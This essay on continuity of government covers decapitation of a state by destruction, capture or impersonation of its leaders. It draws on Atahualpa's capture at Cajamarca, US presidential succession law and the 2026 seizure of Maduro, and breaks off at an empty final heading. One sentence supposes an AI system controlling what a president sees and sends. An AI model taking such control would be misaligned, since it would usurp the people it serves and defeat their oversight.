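# Continuity of government and devolved command as protection against the loss, capture or impersonation of a state's leaders

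## Three ways a state can lose its centre: destruction, capture and impersonation

Continuity of government is the set of laws, places, people and communications that a state prepares so that lawful government survives an attack. Devolved command serves a similar purpose in the military by allowing lower commanders to act on standing instructions without new orders from the centre. States prepare both against decapitation, the attempt to disable a whole country or its forces by removing its leaders or their ability to command. Many of the arrangements now in use date from the nuclear age, but the worry is much older. A state's central command is the people and channels through which it gives its highest lawful orders. The Spanish seizure of the Inca ruler Atahualpa in 1532, an early and well-documented case, shows that a state can lose its central command in more than one way.

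### Cajamarca, 1532–33

In September 1532 Francisco Pizarro led a small expedition inland from the coast of Peru to look for Atahualpa, whose generals were winning a civil war against his brother Huascar. *Reports on the Discovery of Peru*, a collection of accounts by Xeres, Astete and other members of the expedition, puts the force at 62 horsemen and 102 foot soldiers. Francisco's brother Hernando gave 60 and 90 in his *Letter to the Royal Audience of Santo Domingo*. On 15 November the Spaniards reached the town of Cajamarca. The riders who visited Atahualpa's camp outside the town guessed that it held more than thirty thousand armed men.

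Atahualpa agreed to visit Pizarro in the town the next day. He left his armed men behind and came with five or six thousand attendants, by Hernando's estimate, who carried at most slings and small darts under their shirts. Pizarro had hidden his cavalry in the halls around the square and kept about twenty men beside him with orders to take Atahualpa alive. A friar went out to talk to Atahualpa about the Christian faith. Atahualpa threw the friar's book to the ground, and Pizarro gave the signal to attack. The fighting lasted about half an hour and killed some two thousand of Atahualpa's people.

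The army outside did nothing. Hernando Pizarro attributed this to nightfall, but he also wrote that the camp was as full the next morning as if nobody were missing, and that his brother told the men to go home. The army may have failed to act partly because the Spaniards had killed the great lords who carried Atahualpa's litter or rode near him, his councillors among them, leaving few people of rank to direct an attack.

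For the next eight or nine months Atahualpa ruled from captivity. He kept his household, and chiefs who ruled thirty thousand people came to kiss his hands and feet. When Pizarro confronted him with rumours that troops were gathering, Atahualpa replied, according to Xeres and colleagues, that there was "no one who would move without his permission". If warriors came, Pizarro could assume that Atahualpa had sent for them and do with him as he pleased. This boast about his authority also staked his life on his army not moving.

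His orders moved a huge amount of treasure. He offered to fill a room 22 feet by 17 with gold to one and a half times a man's height, and to fill it twice more with silver. Relay runners could carry word to the capital, Cuzco, in five days, and he told his captains there to send two thousand porters with gold and silver. Hernando Pizarro rode with about twenty horsemen to the coastal shrine of Pachacamac, and villages on the way fed his party and supplied porters. At Jauja he found Atahualpa's leading general, Chalcuchima, with a reported 35,000 men. Chalcuchima hesitated for some days, then went back with him to Cajamarca and became a prisoner too.

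Some of Atahualpa's orders from captivity went against the Spaniards' wishes. Pizarro wanted to see Huascar, who he had heard was the elder and principal lord. In a chronicle that Clements Markham translated, Atahualpa feared what would follow if his brother arrived alive. Hernando Pizarro wrote that Atahualpa had Huascar killed to stop the Spaniards from restoring him, though Atahualpa blamed his captains. The killing protected Atahualpa's position and removed the person around whom a rival government could most easily have formed.

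The ransom was complete by 3 May 1533, according to the chronology that the editor Philip Means added to Pedro Pizarro's *Relation of the Discovery and Conquest of the Kingdoms of Peru*, but Atahualpa was not released. Francisco Pizarro had a notary proclaim that Atahualpa was free of his promise but would stay a prisoner until more Spaniards arrived. Pizarro then accused him of summoning an army from Quito and had him strangled. Means dated the execution to 29 August; others put it on 26 July. The fullest defence of the charge is in *An Account of the Conquest of Peru* (translated 1917), by Pizarro's secretary, Sancho. Pizarro had prompted him to write it in order to regain the emperor's favour. *Reading between the Lines at Cajamarca*, by the historian R. Alan Covey (2019), finds little evidence for the plot.

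Pizarro filled the vacancy at once by offering the assembled chiefs another son of the old emperor. Sancho explained that Pizarro did this because the chiefs were used to obeying "a sole lord", and without one each would rule independently. They answered that they would obey this man or anyone else Pizarro gave them. The new ruler died at Jauja within months. Pizarro then encouraged both Chalcuchima, who wanted Atahualpa's son on the throne, and the lords of Cuzco, who wanted one of their own.

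By then the Incas and the Spaniards were fighting openly. Inca captains had gathered troops around Jauja and burned half the town to deny the Spaniards shelter. Spanish cavalry caught a detachment of six hundred and killed nearly all of them. Another general, Quizquiz, held Cuzco until the Spaniards took it in November 1533. In 1536 Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as ruler, rebelled and besieged the city for ten months.

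The army stood still while Atahualpa was a captive and fought once he was dead, but the difference can't be put down to his captivity alone. By then the Spaniards were also marching on the capital, which gave the generals a new reason to fight. Covey points out that Cajamarca was an ambush during diplomacy, that nobody present took it for the conquest of an empire, and that Pizarro already knew Huascar to be the acknowledged Inca. Many of Atahualpa's subjects had no wish to rescue him, and at Jauja the townspeople welcomed the Spaniards and pointed out where his soldiers were hiding. The episode therefore can't show that seizing one man brings down a united state, but it does show, in unusual detail, how a captor can use an office without holding it.

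### Destruction, capture and impersonation

When a ruler dies, others can fill the vacancy. They may quarrel over it, or an enemy may fill it first, as Pizarro did, but everyone can see that the old ruler's orders have stopped. A captured ruler still holds office, so no successor has a claim to it, and orders keep coming from the person entitled to give them, but now to the captor's benefit.

Chalcuchima commanded an army at Jauja, several weeks' march from his ruler. At that distance, the ruler could have been killed, captured or impersonated.

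*Destruction* means that an enemy kills the state's leaders or cuts them off. The general hears that his ruler is dead, or hears nothing. Either way he has no orders, a problem that a line of succession (the legal order in which officials take over when the top office is vacant or its holder cannot serve) or standing instructions would solve.

*Capture* means that someone else controls the centre and issues orders through it. A general who receives a genuine order must then decide whether he should still obey a ruler who is under guard. Authentication, which checks that an order came from someone entitled to give it, does not help him decide, because the order did come from the ruler.

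In *impersonation*, someone else issues orders in the centre's name. The ruler may be safe in his palace and know nothing about it. Authentication is the main defence against this, and the general's mistake would be to believe a false messenger.

Real cases mix these three threats. At Cajamarca the Spaniards captured the ruler and destroyed his council in the same half hour. The theft of a ruler's seal falls somewhere between capture and impersonation, as does an AI system's control over what a president sees and sends. The distinction still matters because a remedy for one threat can make another worse. Spreading authority among many people helps against destruction, since an enemy must then find and kill all of them, but it also gives the enemy more people to seize, bribe or imitate.

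Capture and impersonation can also do damage by causing inaction. The Spaniards needed Atahualpa's troops to stay where they were and the villages to carry gold, and had little need for him to order the troops into battle. An order to stand down is easier to obey than an order to attack, and probably less likely to arouse suspicion.

### Always and never

Nuclear weapons turned these into engineering problems. Specialists distinguish positive control, the assurance that forces will use their weapons when lawfully ordered to, from negative control, the assurance that they will not use them without such an order. Atahualpa's boast describes an army under nearly perfect negative control, but no positive control remained once his captors decided what he could safely say.

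A government wants its weapons always to work when it orders their use and never to work otherwise, but most measures that help with one goal hinder the other. The political scientist Peter Feaver named this the always/never dilemma. Locks and codes guard against a rogue officer, but they can also make the weapon unusable if the person with the code dies. Giving the code to more officers reduces that risk but makes it easier for a rogue officer to use the weapon.

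Suppose, using invented numbers, that each person with authority to order a response has a 30% chance of surviving a surprise attack and carries a 0.1% risk per year of unauthorised use (through madness, error or mutiny, say), and that all these events are independent. With one holder, the chance that someone can respond is 30%. With seven, it is one minus the probability that all seven die, or 1 − 0.7⁷, which is about 92%. The yearly risk of at least one unauthorised use rises from 0.1% to 1 − 0.999⁷, or about 0.7%.

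| Holders of authority | Chance that at least one survives an attack | Yearly chance of at least one unauthorised use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 66% | 0.3% |
| 7 | 92% | 0.7% |
| 15 | 99.5% | 1.5% |

Each additional holder raises the chance of a response by less than the one before, but adds roughly the same 0.1 percentage point to the yearly risk of unauthorised use. The seventh holder raises the chance of a response by about 3.5 percentage points, and the fifteenth by 0.2. Over thirty years, the risk from seven holders accumulates to about a 19% chance of at least one unauthorised use.

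The survival column matters only in a year when an attack comes, whereas the misuse column applies every year. Going from one holder to seven adds 62 percentage points to the chance of a response. If the chance of an attack is 1% a year, this lowers the yearly chance of an unanswered attack by about 0.6 percentage points, almost exactly the added risk of unauthorised use. If the chance of an attack is 0.1% a year, the added risk is about ten times the gain. This comparison treats a failure to retaliate and an accidental war as equally bad, which few people would accept. It also leaves out deterrence, the main argument for having more holders. An enemy who expects a response 92% of the time may never attack.

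This result depends heavily on the assumption that each holder's survival is independent of the others'. If all seven share one bunker that has a 0.3 probability of surviving, the chance of a response drops back to 30%, the same as with one holder. If they are together in half of all possible attacks and scattered in the other half, the chance is about 61%. Dispersal helps only to the extent that no single bomb, broken communications link or traitor with a list of addresses can put all the holders out of action.

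Correlation affects the risk of misuse differently. If the seven commanders can only go wrong together, the yearly chance of an unauthorised use falls back to 0.1%, but all seven act when it happens. In practice, a shared cause is more likely to add to the individual risks than to replace them. For example, a false report that the capital has been destroyed, if it reached all seven within the same hour, would give each of them a new reason to act.

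### What sets a measure off

Standing instructions take effect only when a trigger condition is met, such as a vacancy in the top office, a detected attack, or a silence that lasts longer than a fixed period. The choice of trigger matters at least as much as the number of people who hold authority, because a measure gives no protection if its trigger never occurs.

A law of succession that took effect on the ruler's death would not have helped the Incas between Atahualpa's capture in November 1532 and his execution, even if it had named an heir and the generals had sworn to obey him. Atahualpa was alive, he held court, and his messages kept arriving. An instruction to act after a month of silence would have failed for the same reason. A rule that suspended a ruler's authority whenever an enemy held him might have worked, since everyone knew where Atahualpa was, but only if someone else had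 the right to invoke it. Even that rule would fail if the captor kept the capture secret.

Triggers can also fire when they shouldn't. A storm can cut a radio link, and an enemy can jam one to make subordinates believe that their leaders are dead. The more freely a measure lets people act once its condition is met, the more an enemy gains by faking the condition. Assessing any protective arrangement therefore means asking what event triggers it, who decides that the event has occurred, and how well an enemy could hide or fake it.

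During the Cold War, American officials considered whether the Soviet Union would attack only the country's leaders. The Office of the Historian's *Paper Prepared in the National Security Council*, a secret staff paper from a June 1980 file, now partly declassified, addresses this question. The staff thought it highly unlikely that the Soviet Union would launch a major intercontinental strike on American forces without also striking the centres of command. They did not believe that it would consider a decapitation attack alone adequate for its war aims, so an attack on the leaders would almost certainly come as part of a large strike on American forces.

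If that was right, the trigger for American emergency measures would have been hard to mistake, since the loss of the president would have coincided with nuclear explosions across the country. But the staff acknowledged that they had no recent direct evidence about Soviet plans for intercontinental war, and they reasoned largely from what they knew of Soviet planning for regional wars. They also considered only destruction, and only by the Soviet Union. The intelligence agencies predicted a period of extreme tension before any war in Europe, but the staff cautioned that such warning depended as much on how national leaders interpreted events as on the intelligence itself.

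## The American line of succession and the plans to keep a government alive

Congress wrote most American succession law to deal with a single death. Eight presidents have died in office, and each time the vice president took over at once. The country has never lost both together, so nobody has used the longer list of successors Congress drew up for that case.

### The line below the vice president

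The Constitution lets Congress declare which "Officer" shall act as president if both the president and the vice president are dead, removed or unable to serve. The first law, in 1792, chose the president pro tempore of the Senate (the senator who presides when the vice president is away) and then the Speaker of the House of Representatives. Its weakness became obvious in 1881, when President James Garfield lived for 79 days after an assassin shot him. Neale (2020), in *Presidential Succession*, a study for Congress's research service, noted that both posts were vacant the whole time. If the vice president had died too, no one would have had a legal claim to act as president. In 1886 Congress replaced the two legislators with members of the Cabinet.

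Harry Truman asked Congress to put legislators back in the line of succession. He had become president in April 1945 and had no vice president, so his own appointee, the Secretary of State, was next in line. Truman thought that no president in a democracy should be able to pick his successor, and that the Speaker came closest to being a nationally elected official. He also thought far better of the Speaker, Sam Rayburn, than of the president pro tempore, according to Ornstein and Marshall's 2026 article *Our Perilous Succession Process*. That may be why the Speaker now comes before the president pro tempore, reversing the order set in 1792.

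Under the Presidential Succession Act of 1947, the Speaker of the House is next in line after the vice president, followed by the president pro tempore of the Senate and then the Cabinet secretaries, in the order in which Congress created their departments. There are now fifteen secretaries in the line, from State to Homeland Security, which makes eighteen people including the vice president. *Vacancy in offices of both President and Vice President* (2024), the current text in the U.S. Code, requires a successor to meet the constitutional requirements for a president, such as natural-born citizenship. The Speaker must resign from Congress before acting as president, even for a day, and a Cabinet secretary who takes the presidential oath automatically resigns as secretary.

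A Speaker or president pro tempore who fills a vacancy in the presidency serves out the term. A Cabinet secretary who fills one might not, because a Speaker or president pro tempore who becomes available later can take over, though a more senior Cabinet secretary can't.

### The Twenty-Fifth Amendment

John Kennedy's assassination in 1963 left the vice presidency empty for almost 14 months, with a Speaker aged 71 and a president pro tempore aged 86 next in line. Such gaps were common, and between 1789 and 1967 the country spent more than 37 years in total without a vice president, according to *The Continuity of the Presidency* (2009). That report is the work of the Continuity of Government Commission, a private body that two Washington research institutes founded after the attacks of 2001.

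The Twenty-Fifth Amendment, ratified in 1967, lets the president nominate a new vice president, whom both houses of Congress must confirm. Gerald Ford and Nelson Rockefeller reached the office this way in the 1970s. Ford's confirmation took seven and a half weeks and Rockefeller's more than four months, so the office can still be vacant for months.

Section 3 of the amendment lets a president who knows he can't serve have the vice president act in his place by writing to the leaders of both houses. He takes his powers back with a second letter. Presidents have formally used Section 3 three times, in 2002, 2007 and 2021, each time because they were under anaesthetic for a routine medical procedure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-Fifth Amendment*.

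Section 4 is for a president who can't or won't declare his own inability:

1. The vice president and a majority of the Cabinet secretaries write to the leaders of both houses that the president is unable to serve. The vice president becomes acting president immediately. Congress may create another body to take the Cabinet's part, but it never has.
2. The president may write back that he is able. He then resumes his powers unless the vice president and a Cabinet majority object within four days.
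3. If they object, Congress decides. It must assemble within 48 hours if it is not in session, and it then has 21 days.
4. The vice president stays in charge only if two-thirds of both houses find the president unable. Otherwise the president returns.

A contested case could therefore last almost four weeks. The wording leaves some room for dispute over who holds power during the four days in the second step, although the drafters meant the vice president to keep it. Removing a president's powers this way is harder than impeachment, which needs only a simple majority in the House before two-thirds of the Senate can convict. The high threshold protects a healthy president from his own Cabinet, but it would also protect a president who was under someone else's control, as long as he could still sign a letter.

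No vice president has ever invoked Section 4. According to an article on Just Security, a law and policy site, the only known case of a Cabinet secretary reportedly supporting its use was that of Betsy DeVos, the education secretary, after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021.

Succession passes on the power to decide, and a successor is free to drop a dead president's instructions. This became a live issue in July 2026, when Donald Trump suggested that he had left orders for the military to devastate Iran if it killed him. In AP's *JD Vance would have final say on US response to Iran*, reporters found that the United States has no automatic mechanism for such a strike. Vance, the vice president, would become commander in chief instantly and could carry out the threat, choose another response or do nothing. (Who may order the use of nuclear weapons is a separate matter.)

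### Keeping someone out of the room

Eighteen successors offer little protection if they are all in the same hall. Since the 1980s, presidents have usually kept one Cabinet member, the designated survivor, at an undisclosed place during the State of the Union address and similar gatherings, though no law requires this. WSB-TV's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) reported that Doug Collins, the secretary of veterans affairs and seventeenth in line, was the designated survivor in both 2025 and 2026.

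On 25 April 2026 a gunman attacked the White House correspondents' dinner at the Washington Hilton. Nobody died. Trump, Vance, the Speaker and the secretaries of state and defence were all there, and nobody had named a designated survivor. The president pro tempore, Charles Grassley, had stayed away, and Ornstein and Marshall wrote that he was the only person in the line of succession absent. Reuters' *Who takes charge if the US president is incapacitated?* (2026) is more cautious, reporting that "many other" Cabinet officials were in the room.

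If the attack had killed everyone ahead of him, Grassley, aged 92, would have served for nearly 33 months. The House could have elected a new Speaker the next morning, but under the Act the new Speaker could not have displaced him.

Todd Blanche was acting attorney general that same week, but the Senate had confirmed him only as deputy, and Reuters considered his place in the line unclear. The 1886 law included Cabinet officers only if the Senate had confirmed them to the office that put them in line. The present law requires Senate confirmation without specifying the post, so the Commission reads it as including acting secretaries, some of whom told the Commission that they had been in the line. After an attack on the capital, many departments would have acting heads within hours, and an obscure acting secretary of state might claim precedence over a surviving secretary of defence.

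### Bunkers, aircraft and directives

The United States began building shelters for its government after the Soviet Union acquired the atomic bomb. Raven Rock, inside a mountain in Pennsylvania, opened in 1953 as a wartime substitute for the Pentagon. Mount Weather, in the Blue Ridge Mountains of Virginia, serves the civilian government. Congress had a shelter under the Greenbrier, a hotel in West Virginia, until a newspaper exposed it in 1992. The historian Garrett Graff described the evacuation plans in The Cullman Times' *What would the government do after a WMD attack?* (2017). Agencies divided their staff into "A", "B" and "C" teams, and helicopters were to collect them from dozens of landing zones around Washington, including a university's sports fields.

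A bunker is a fixed target, and Soviet missiles became accurate enough to threaten it and fast enough to arrive before helicopters could bring leaders there. From 1961 to 1990 the Air Force therefore kept a command aircraft, code-named Looking Glass, in the air around the clock with a general on board. The president has a larger one, a converted Boeing 747, and the Air Force ordered its replacement in 2024. An aircraft is hard to find and hit, but it has to refuel and land somewhere, and the commanders on board depend on radio links to reach their forces.

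Presidents have directed all this through a long series of orders, many of them secret. In 1952 Truman told every department to plan how to keep its essential functions going. Dwight Eisenhower arranged for leading businessmen to take charge of whole industries after an attack. John Kennedy gave the planning to a single office. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Continuity of Government*, each department under these orders decided which functions were essential and how many people they needed, and kept its own line of succession, which most published and a few classified.

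In 2007 George W. Bush directed planners to assume that no warning would come, to disperse leaders and staff geographically in advance, and to have agencies fully working at alternate sites within 12 hours. Barack Obama replaced that directive with a new policy in 2016. In March 2025 Trump ordered a review of all national continuity policies within 180 days. Congress last changed the Succession Act in 2006, when it added the secretary of homeland security.

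### The secret teams of the 1980s

Planners had long assumed that the president would die in the first minutes of a nuclear war. The successor might be a secretary of agriculture with no experience of defence or foreign affairs. Ronald Reagan's administration therefore set up a secret programme, the Presidential Successor Support System, to give such a successor an experienced staff. Former senior officials would travel to a bunker, ready to serve as the new president's chief of staff. They included Donald Rumsfeld, then in private business, and Dick Cheney, then a member of the House.

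The journalist James Mann, who interviewed participants for an account published in 2004, reported that there were three teams. Each had a Cabinet member ready to act as president and would go to a different place, so that if Soviet forces found one team, another could take over. Participants rehearsed this at least once a year.

The constitutional objection is that the plan could have produced a president whom the law did not recognise, because the Cabinet member on the surviving team might have ranked below a Speaker or a secretary of state who was alive elsewhere. According to Mann, the planners also decided against reconvening Congress because they thought it would take too long and that a new Speaker might have a better claim to the presidency than the person the team had installed. A defender could answer that after a nuclear attack the forces need one commander with working communications,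 and that a lawful successor whom nobody can reach is no use to them. That is a serious argument for the first few hours, but a poor reason to keep Congress from meeting for months.

Keeping the teams secret makes it harder for an enemy to kill them, but it also means that neither the public nor most of the armed forces know whom to expect. Graff asked in The Cullman Times how citizens should decide between several unknown officials who each claimed to be in charge. An impostor would benefit from the same confusion. The current version of these plans, known as Enduring Constitutional Government, is entirely classified, and Graff reported that even members of Congress can't see it.

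### 30 March 1981

A gunman shot Reagan outside the Washington Hilton, the hotel that hosted the dinner in 2026. Reagan had surgery under general anaesthetic that afternoon. Vice President George H. W. Bush was on an aircraft over Texas with no secure voice link to the White House. At the hospital, FBI agents took Reagan's clothes as evidence, along with the card he would have used to identify himself when ordering a nuclear strike.

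When reporters asked the deputy press secretary who was running the government, he could not answer. Alexander Haig, the secretary of state, hurried to the podium and told them, "I am in control here." He said the constitutional order ran from the president to the vice president to the secretary of state. This was wrong, as the Speaker and the president pro tempore both came before him. Haig later insisted he had meant only that he was managing the White House until Bush returned, and his full statement did mention that he was waiting for Bush. Before Bush returned, Haig also argued with the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, over whether Weinberger had raised the readiness of the nuclear bomber crews.

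The White House counsel had drafts of the letters that would have transferred power to Bush, but another aide took them and locked them in his own safe. Reagan's staff did not want to alarm the public or make the president look weak. By evening, Bush was back in Washington and Reagan was out of surgery.

The Cabinet stayed together, the vice president got home, and no foreign power took advantage. But for several hours the president was plainly unable to act, and nobody had authority to act in his place. The amendment had a procedure for this situation, but the people who could have started it chose not to. When Reagan had another operation in 1985, he handed his powers to Bush in a letter that disclaimed any use of Section 3, and the Congressional Research Service classes that transfer as informal.

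### 11 September 2001

George W. Bush was visiting a school in Florida when the hijacked aircraft hit the World Trade Center. Secret Service agents took Cheney, by now vice president, to the shelter under the White House. Officials activated the continuity plans that morning, and a security detail took the Speaker, Dennis Hastert, out of the capital. The first three people in the chain were soon in different places, as the planners had intended, and the secretary of state was already away in Peru.

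Communications worked much less well. Bush had trouble reaching key officials from Air Force One, and his line to the White House shelter kept failing. A report that someone had threatened the aircraft by its code name reached the president's party and added to the reasons for keeping him away from Washington. The report turned out to be a misunderstanding inside the government, not a forgery.

The order to shoot down hijacked airliners shows how fragile the chain of command was. Cheney passed it on shortly after 10:10, several minutes after the last hijacked aircraft had crashed in Pennsylvania. He and Bush both later said that the president had approved the order by telephone. The national commission that investigated the attacks found no documentary evidence of that call, though it noted that the records were incomplete. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, sat beside Cheney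 and remembered hearing his side of a call with the president about the fighter patrols. The vice president is not in the military chain of command, so the order was valid only if the president had approved it, and the only evidence that he had was people's memories. Air defence commanders in New York State did not pass the order to their pilots because they were unsure how the pilots should carry it out.

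Police cleared the Capitol, and members of Congress scattered without an agreed place to meet. In the following weeks Congress began naming its own designated survivor, and Bush started rotating dozens of senior civil servants through bunkers outside Washington.

### The gaps that the Commission found

The Commission opened its 2009 report with a scenario in which an airliner hits the Capitol during the State of the Union address. The secretary of agriculture, the designated survivor, hesitates for over an hour because he can't be sure that everyone above him is dead. He takes the oath, and thirteen hours later an injured Speaker displaces him. The president then wakes up, resumes office and collapses again. Both stand-ins have resigned their posts to serve, so neither is still in the line of succession. An undersecretary of state takes over for a day or two, until the Senate elects a new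 president pro tempore.

Every successor in the line works in Washington. The Commission proposed cutting the Cabinet part of the line to its four senior members and adding four or five new officers who would live elsewhere, perhaps former presidents or secretaries of state. These new officers would receive security briefings at least monthly. The designated survivor custom helps only partly, because it protects one person on a few evenings a year and officials can easily overlook it, as they did in April 2026. A renewed commission, which reported in 2022, dropped the idea of outside officers and recommended succession by the Cabinet alone, according to Election Law Blog's summary. That would be simpler but would leave the whole line in one city.

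Whether the Constitution allows legislators in the line of succession has been disputed since the first Succession Act, in 1792. James Madison argued that year that "Officer" in the succession clause meant an official of the executive branch, and many scholars agree. The Constitution bars anyone who holds an office under the United States from sitting in Congress, which suggests that members of Congress are not such officers. Howard Wasserman, a law professor whose testimony Neale quotes, replied that the clause says "Officer" without the usual "of the United States", and that the Constitution elsewhere calls the Speaker an officer of the House. Men who had helped draft the Constitution took both sides in 1792. That year's vote is weak evidence of what the clause means, because the Senate's majority wanted to keep Thomas Jefferson, then secretary of state, out of the line.

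Both readings are arguable, but the question would come before the courts only after an attack, with a Speaker and a secretary of state both claiming to command the armed forces. The same attack might also have left the Supreme Court without the six justices it needs for a quorum.

Divided party control makes such a dispute more likely. Neale counted 42 years between 1947 and 2019 in which the party opposing the president held at least one house of Congress. When that party holds the House, an assassin could give it the presidency by killing the president and vice president. Truman's defenders answer that the Speaker has at least won an election, though only in one district.

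The rule that lets a later Speaker displace a Cabinet member serving as acting president has few defenders. Congress included it so that a Speaker who was out of reach in the first hours would not permanently lose the chance to serve as acting president. But it also allows the House to threaten an acting president with replacement whenever he resists its wishes. Critics also think the rule is unconstitutional, because under Article II an acting president serves until the disability ends or the country elects a president.

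The Twenty-Fifth Amendment has no procedure for a vice president who is alive but incapacitated. Section 4 requires the vice president's participation, so if a stroke disabled him, the Cabinet couldn't declare the president unable to serve. The Succession Act covers the inability of both but doesn't name anyone who may declare it. Goldstein (2020), in *Planning for Presidential Continuity*, treats these double cases as a separate class of problem. Cheney, who had a long history of heart disease, wrote a secret letter of resignation and left it with his staff in case he became incapacitated. The letter would have created a vacancy that could be filled under the law, without anyone having to declare him unable to serve. It also gave an aide the power to decide when his vice presidency ended.

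An attack could leave Congress unable to meet. Most governors can appoint replacement senators within days, but the Constitution requires elections to fill House seats. The Continuity of Government Commission's *Preserving Our Institutions* (2003) put the average wait for those elections at four months and recommended a constitutional amendment to allow temporary appointments. Opponents replied that voters had always elected every member of the House, and that preserving this was worth some delay. Congress instead passed a law in 2005 that requires special elections within 49 days if more than a hundred seats fall vacant, and the House changed its quorum rules to count only members who are alive and able to attend.

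Under the new House rule, three members make a quorum in the Commission's scenario, where only five are fit to attend. Those three could elect a Speaker, who could then displace an acting president drawn from the Cabinet. The rule is meant to let the House keep working after a massacre, but it might also let someone who controlled three frightened legislators choose the president.

Almost all of these gaps remain. When Donna Shalala, a co-chair of the renewed commission, gave Congress *Ensuring the Continuity of Congress* (2022), she still called mass vacancies in the House the core problem. A fellow member wrote in Washington Monthly that the new recommendations appeared "to little fanfare". Ornstein, who advised both commissions and so has a stake in their proposals, blames congressional leaders who don't want to give up their place in the line of succession.

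### Who declares it

All of this law depends on a vacancy or a declared inability. A death is usually easy to recognise, but even then the Commission's secretary of agriculture waited for over an hour. An inability has no legal effect until someone declares it, and the people who may do so have reasons to hold back, as they did in 1981. The amendment doesn't define inability, so a vice president could apply it to a president held by an enemy, but only if he knew that the president was not free. The question of a captured president arose in a different form in Venezuela in January 2026.

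Woodrow Wilson had a stroke in October 1919 and stayed out of sight for most of the remaining seventeen months of his term. His wife and a close adviser carried papers in and brought back what they described as his wishes. The Twenty-fifth Amendment did not yet exist, but the Constitution already allowed the vice president to act for a disabled president. The vice president, Thomas Marshall, refused to challenge Wilson. The secretary of state, Robert Lansing, called the Cabinet together without Wilson. In February 1920 Lansing received a written request in Wilson's name to explain himself, and he was out of office within days.

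## Venezuela in January 2026: a president seized and a lawful successor

In the early hours of 3 January 2026, American special forces entered a military complex in Caracas and seized Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, and his wife, Cilia Flores. They flew them to New York, where Maduro pleaded not guilty to drug-trafficking charges and stayed in jail. The raid followed months of American strikes on boats that Washington accused of smuggling drugs. Its aftermath is the clearest recent example of a line of succession being used because a leader was captured rather than because he died.

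### The first three days

The vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, was on Margarita Island, off the north coast, where her brother was on holiday. She and her colleagues at first thought the Americans had killed Maduro, according to Cortellessa's *How Delcy Rodríguez Went From Maduro Loyalist to Trump Proxy*, an interview published in Time in July. That morning she told state television that she did not know where he was and demanded proof that he was alive. By law, his death would have required an election within 30 days.

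That afternoon Qatari officials helped arrange a call between her and Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state. She asked whether Maduro was alive, and American officials sent her photographs of him aboard a helicopter. Rubio then told her to meet American demands or face continued military pressure. She agreed to the demands, and an aide told Cortellessa that she saw no viable alternative.

In public, however, she appeared on television with ministers and military commanders, denounced the raid and demanded Maduro's release. "There is only one president in this country, and his name is Nicolás Maduro," she said, in a broadcast that still captioned her as vice president, according to KIOS's *Venezuelans wonder who's in charge as Trump claims contact with Maduro's deputy*. Donald Trump had already told reporters that she had promised Rubio, "We'll do whatever you need." If he was describing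 the same call, she had accepted the American terms before the broadcast, and the officers watching had no way to know that.

Late that evening the high court ordered her to exercise all the powers of the presidency in an acting capacity. The defence minister, Vladimir Padrino López, endorsed the order on 4 January, as CBS News reported in *Venezuela's military recognizes Vice President Delcy Rodriguez as acting leader*. She took the oath on 5 January.

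### A forced absence

Venezuela's constitution (English text in Constitute Project's *Venezuela (Bolivarian Republic of) 1999 (rev. 2009)*) treats a president's absence as either temporary or permanent. Article 233 lists the events that make it permanent: death, resignation, removal by the high court, permanent disability certified by a medical board, abandonment of the post as declared by the National Assembly, and recall by the voters. The list does not include capture by a foreign power. Article 234 covers temporary absence but doesn't define it.

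| Classification | Who governs | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary (Article 234) | Vice president | 90 days, plus another 90 if the Assembly extends it |
| Permanent, in the first four years of the term (Article 233) | Vice president | Until an election, due within 30 days |
| Permanent, in the last two years of the term (Article 233) | Vice president | Until the term ends |
| "Forced absence" (the court's order) | Vice president | No limit set |

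The classification of Maduro's absence did not affect who took over on 3 January, because the vice president governs in every row of the table. It did affect how long she could stay and whether the country would vote. A permanent absence would have meant an election, because Maduro's six-year term had begun only in January 2025.

Venezuela's high court, the Tribunal Supremo de Justicia (2026), acted on its own initiative. It called Maduro's situation an *ausencia forzosa*, or forced absence, and said the constitution had no literal provision for it. The court relied on Article 234 and on the vice president's power to stand in during temporary absences (citing the wrong paragraph for that power), but expressly did not decide whether this absence was temporary or permanent. CBS News reported that the appointment was for 90 days, but the order contains no such term.

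There is a good argument for not declaring the office vacant. If capture created a vacancy, an enemy could permanently remove a president by abducting him, even if he later got free. But Article 234 already met that concern by holding the office open for up to 180 days, and the new category only removed that time limit.

The Venezuelan constitutional lawyer José Ignacio Hernández argued in *Constitutional Authoritarian Populism in Venezuela after Maduro* (2026) that the judges had sidestepped both articles to spare the ruling party an election. The same chamber had done something similar in January 2013, when it declared no vacancy and let Maduro, then vice president, govern while Hugo Chávez was ill in Cuba. Hernández overlooked the order's use of Article 234, but he was right about the order's effect. He proposed that the Assembly declare that Maduro had abandoned his post, but this description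 fits poorly because soldiers had seized him.

Rodríguez was a lawful successor only if Maduro was a lawful president. The United States and independent observers say Maduro stole the 2024 election, and many people believe that the opposition's candidate, Edmundo González, won it. Hours after the raid, the opposition leader, María Corina Machado, called on González to take office as commander-in-chief. But the generals backed Rodríguez, and Trump said Machado lacked the support to lead the country.

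### What the succession preserved

Almost everyone below Maduro kept his job at first. Rodríguez's brother Jorge still ran the National Assembly, Diosdado Cabello the interior ministry and the police, and Padrino López the armed forces. Padrino López told citizens to go back to work and school. At the end of January Rodríguez received the military's baton of command and a replica of Simón Bolívar's sword, according to INE's *RESUMEN NOTAS ENERO 2026*, a digest of official press releases.

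The state also kept its standing abroad. In May Rodríguez argued Venezuela's claim to a disputed region of Guyana at the International Court of Justice, where she was received as a head of state. The Human Rights Foundation condemned this reception in *Delcy Rodríguez's Trip to the Hague Took Her to the Wrong Court* (2026). By November she felt secure enough to spend days touring Turkey and the Gulf.

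Several of Maduro's allies lost their posts. In January, Rodríguez dismissed the head of Maduro's security and his industry minister. Padrino López lost the defence ministry after eleven years and moved to agriculture. Runrun.es' *A seis meses de la extracción* (2026) counts more than 50 appointments by Rodríguez in six months. By November the inner circle had narrowed, and La Opinión's *Nunca he deseado participar en elecciones* described a triumvirate of Rodríguez, her brother and Cabello.

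### Pressure on the successor

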